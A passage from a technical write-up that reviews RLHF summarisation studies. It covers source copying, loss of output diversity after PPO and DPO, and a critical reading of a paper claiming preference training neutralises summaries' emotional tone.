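The Reddit results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the news results. The more carefully trained labellers of the 2020 study also rated the opening sentences of news articles above the references, so that preference can be reasonable. But those labellers gave low marks to simple extracts from Reddit posts, whereas the 2019 labellers chose a post's first three sentences over its reference 97% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the references, since the 2020 study filtered them and set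 a tighter length limit.

### Overlap in the 2020 models

Stiennon and colleagues reported less copying after working more closely with their labellers. The table shows bigram overlap with the source as a percentage. None of these models were trained specifically on news.

| Model | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 66.7 | 61.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
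| Supervised on Reddit | 49.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| Trained on Reddit feedback | 53.3 | 46.0 | 64.8 | 51.2 |

The 6.7B feedback model copied slightly less than its supervised baseline on Reddit and clearly less on news. The 1.3B feedback model copied more than its baseline on both, so the table doesn't show that human feedback reduces copying in general. The human references for news had an overlap of 36.8%, well below that of every model.

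Better labelling is only one possible reason why the 2020 policies didn't become copiers. They were also larger, were trained on labels collected in batches and on more heavily filtered data, and started PPO from a supervised baseline. The supervised baseline may matter most. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a supervised model, whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, even though the labellers came from the same company and had the same instructions. No experiment changed only the labelling, and the two studies measured copying differently, so the effect of each change is unknown.

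In the 2020 data, on pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised baseline, labellers preferred the summary with more overlap 56% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 58% of the time. Yet the policy trained against that reward model copied less than the baseline, perhaps because other features raised the reward more.

### How similar a policy's summaries are

A policy can copy very little and still write nearly the same summary every time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this on Reddit TL;DR with a 7B model. For each of 500 posts they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 and compared them in three ways:

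- Distinct word sequences: the number of different sequences of one to five words, adjusted so that shorter outputs have no advantage.
- Difference in meaning: a model turns each summary into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs.
- Logical difference: an entailment model counts contradictions between summaries as diversity and counts entailments against it.

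They calculated each score in two ways, per input (among the 16 summaries of one post) and across inputs (among single summaries of different posts). High per-input diversity means that a policy describes the same post in many ways. Low across-input diversity suggests that it writes in the same style whatever the post is about.

After PPO, per-input diversity in wording and meaning was much lower than in the supervised baseline. Diversity across inputs also fell, but much less. The logical measure, which tracks how often summaries contradict each other, showed no clear difference in either case. Models of other sizes from a different family showed the same pattern.

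Best-of-16 also used a reward model, but its diversity across inputs was at least as high as the supervised baseline's on the first two measures. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the fall, and that PPO must contribute. Best-of-16 also changes the distribution much less than PPO usually does, so the amount of optimisation may matter as well as the method.

The training objective itself causes some loss of variety, because the best policy multiplies each summary's baseline probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to write two summaries whose scores differ by 0.2. The reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy would write that summary about 55 ($e^4$) times as often as the other, or 98% of the time.

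Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered per-input diversity as well as performance, and they leave the reason as an open question. By the formula above, a stronger penalty should instead preserve diversity, since a $\beta$ of 0.2 would leave the split at 73% to 27%.

A loss of variety matters little to someone who receives one good summary. But generating many summaries and keeping the best is of little use if they are nearly identical, and labellers can't provide data to train the reward model on kinds of summary that the policy no longer writes.

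### Later measurements of diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3, an open 7B model whose developers released the intermediate versions that most companies keep private. The researchers again drew 16 outputs per prompt, for 15 tasks including Reddit TL;DR, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed, averaged over all 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. The Think models learned to reason step by step before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly.

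| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Much of the loss happened before any preference training. Studies that start from a supervised baseline, such as Kirk and colleagues', can't detect that part. Preference training still had a large effect on the Instruct models, where DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points. The drop was largest on summarisation and code reasoning.

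Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the loss to the training data. The Think models imitated text from only two other models, while the Instruct models learned from more sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Instruct fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model.

These results broadly support the earlier finding but don't repeat it exactly. Olmo's preference pairs came partly from model judgements, and its reinforcement learning stage rewarded checkable answers. The number of distinct word sequences also stayed stable or rose, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that it fell. Olmo's later versions expressed much the same content in varied wording, so counting distinct word sequences alone would have missed the narrowing of content. Human writers may still vary their words more, as the references did in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse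 and colleagues.

The narrower models wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4.1-mini. Win rates on the two news datasets rose from 26–48% for the pretrained model to 83–95% for the finished Think and Instruct models, so some of the lost variety probably consisted of bad summaries. For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct outputs. The share that remained ranged from less than 10% on one coding benchmark to 83% on a test of following instructions. Summaries have no single correct answer, but a similar test could measure diversity among only those summaries that pass a claim-level audit.

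Developers can also reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty during training. On Reddit TL;DR, it reports average diversity gains of 18% for a 1B model and 14% for a 3B model over ordinary PPO. The extra diversity is useful only if accuracy and coverage do not fall.

### Emotional tone

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report that preference training also makes summaries more neutral in tone. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Reddit TL;DR and CNN/DailyMail, keeping only sources with a clearly positive or negative tone. A classifier scored each summary's sentiment. The variance of these scores across the dataset is high when summaries are strongly positive or negative and low when most are neutral.

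| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised baseline | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | none | 0.210 | | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

Variance depends on the square of the scores, so these percentages overstate the change in tone. If every score shrank towards neutral by the same proportion, a 65% fall in variance would mean the scores were about 41% weaker. The paper's summary gives the reduction as 30–40%, but the reduction is outside that range in all three PPO settings.

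All six trained policies had lower variance than the baseline. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs rated the RLHF summaries more neutral, with an average of 2.1 against 3.4. The gap in sentiment between sources and summaries also widened, which suggests the summaries lost some of the sources' tone. Length could explain part of this, because extra neutral facts in a longer summary would dilute an emotional phrase.

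The explanation is much weaker than the observation. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the lower variance to the KL penalty, which they think suppresses rare, emotional words. But the supervised baseline had the highest variance, at 0.210. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to that baseline, and an extremely strong one should bring the variance back to 0.210. In the table, the variance instead falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, under both PPO and DPO.

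A word also doesn't incur a penalty just for being rare. Suppose the baseline gives "furious" a probability of 2% at some point in a summary. If the policy also gives it 2%, the log-ratio is 0 and there is no penalty. If training has cut the probability to 1%, the log-ratio is −0.69, and with a $\beta$ of 0.05 the policy earns a small bonus of 0.035 when it writes "furious". This pushes the word's probability back towards the baseline's.

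Krasitskii and colleagues support their explanation by splitting the influence of each part of the training objective on emotional words into positive and negative shares. They state that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence, but their table shows that 82% of the KL penalty's own influence was negative, compared with 75% for clipping and 58% for the reward model. Each row adds up to 100%, so the figures don't show how much of the total suppression came from the penalty.

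Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with its text. It describes abstractive summaries, which use new wording, as losing the most sentiment variance, but they have the highest variance in its comparison of summary types. It also reports stronger suppression in Finnish and Hungarian, but summaries in those languages have higher variance than the English ones, and the paper doesn't give a supervised baseline for each language.

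In one experiment, the researchers weakened the KL penalty on emotional words only. At a $\beta$ of 0.10, variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how much they weakened it. This fits both their explanation and the puzzling trend in the main table, where variance is higher when $\beta$ is lower. They describe this as an 18–22% reduction in drift, but the variances imply a recovery of 42–52% of the lost variance.

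The trend may still be real, because Kirk and colleagues independently found that a stronger penalty reduced diversity on the same Reddit task. One possible cause lies in how the penalty enters the reward:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}} = -\beta\log\pi^{\text{RL}} + \beta\log\pi^{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term on the right rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many summaries, and the second rewards text to which the baseline assigns high probability. The two terms balance at the optimum. If PPO stops well short of the optimum, the second term might dominate and favour the baseline's most typical, perhaps blandest, summaries. Neither study tested this. A mistake in the code or in how the researchers recorded $\beta$ could also produce the trend in the sentiment results.

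The tables of Krasitskii and colleagues don't include the KL divergence of the trained policies, which would show whether the stronger penalty worked as intended. A better test would repeat each setting with several random seeds, record the KL divergence and add a run with a very large $\beta$. If the policy from that run stays close to the baseline but its summaries still score as much more neutral, the measurement is probably wrong, because nearly identical policies can't differ much in tone.
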